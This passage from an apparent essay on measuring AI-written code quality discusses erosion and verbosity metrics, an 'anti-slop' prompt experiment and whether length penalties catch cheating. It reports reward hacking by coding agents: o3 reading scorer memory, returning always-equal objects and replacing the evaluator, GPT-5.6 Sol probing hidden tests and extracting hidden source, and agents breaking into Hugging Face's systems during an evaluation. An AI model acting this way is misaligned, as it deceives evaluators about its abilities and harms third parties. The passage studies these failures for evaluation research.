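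It's less clear how much harder this makes an audit. Repetition barely slowed readers in Lage and colleagues' experiments. The well-known human-written library `transformers` has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it implements each family of models separately. That may even make it easier to check a single family.

Program length predicted the cost of further work better than the new measures did. Line count had a correlation of 0.50 with what the agent spent on the next checkpoint, compared with 0.17 for erosion. Programs get longer and checkpoints more expensive as a problem goes on, which may account for part of that correlation. The cost is also only what an agent spends to extend the code, and other things may make the code hard for a person to check.

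Erosion would make a poor penalty by itself because it is easy to game. The 100-line function in the example has 18 decisions. If an agent splits it into two functions with nine decisions each, both have a complexity of 10, so erosion drops from 0.61 to zero even though an auditor still has to follow the same 18 decisions.

### Telling agents to write less

Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether instructions could prevent the decay. Their "anti-slop" prompt told agents to avoid very large functions, heavy nesting, unnecessary checks, trivial wrappers, variables used only once and comments that a person wouldn't write. It also asked for appropriate documentation, so it wasn't just a request for short code.

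| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints with every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 | Plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT 5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | Plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |

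The prompt made the code much less repetitive and less concentrated in large functions. The code started at a better level but still generally got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Only GPT 5.4 ended with cleaner code than it began with.

The loss in capability is uncertain. GPT 5.5 fell from 29 to 18 fully correct checkpoints out of 196, while GPT 5.3 Codex stayed at 22. The paper reports one run for each combination, so some of the difference may be chance. Some may also come from the instruction to avoid extra checks, since the hidden tests include cases where the program has to handle an error, but the researchers didn't test the instructions separately.

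None of this involved a penalty during training. Such a penalty would give the agent a stronger incentive to write cleaner code than an instruction does, because the agent receives the instruction only at the start of each checkpoint and loses nothing by ignoring it.

### Exploits in the submitted code

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cheating by OpenAI's o3 in tests of programming and AI research. METR evaluates the abilities of AI models. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. It submitted code that searched the running scorer's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and stopped the scorer from timing the code properly. In another task, it returned an object that counts as equal to anything, like `Yes` in the shop example. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with a version that always reports success.

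All three exploits were visible in o3's code. The post shows only a few lines of each, so their full length is unclear from it. The core of the first is three lines that call a helper to look for the answer, check that the helper found it, and return it. A six-line comment above them explains the shortcut and mentions a real solution for use outside the scorer. A length penalty would favour deleting both the comment and the solution.

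Reviewers can miss a visible exploit. METR reports that cheating is sometimes easy to recognise because the model describes its strategy, but that other cases require careful reading and familiarity with the task. Its reviewers looked only at runs with suspiciously high scores and runs flagged by another language model. When METR compared these two ways of selecting runs on an older model, each missed cheating that the other found.

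o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large collection of tasks and in at least 30 per cent on a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests the difference may be because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks, though those tasks may also have been harder. Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on one of the research tasks, where it still planned to cheat in most runs, whereas the anti-slop prompt had at least changed the style of the code.

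### Gaming outside the program

A year later, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not get a reliable measurement because the model cheated so often. A model has a time horizon of one hour, for example, if it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
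|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

Two of METR's examples would be hard to detect by reading the final program. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In either case, an agent could then submit a short, readable program with no trace of how it obtained the information.

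If the model copied a correct solution, the program works, but its score misrepresents the model's ability. If the model saw the hidden tests, it could write a long list of special cases, which a length penalty would still count against. The Occam bound also still holds for a short program. But neither the penalty nor the bound accounts for the model having copied the solution or seen the tests.

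An agent can also do harm outside the program it submits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. A penalty on the text of a submitted program would not have counted the commands they ran or the messages they sent to one another. An agent that broke into a company's servers and then submitted the ten-line shop function would lose as many points for length as one that wrote the function honestly.
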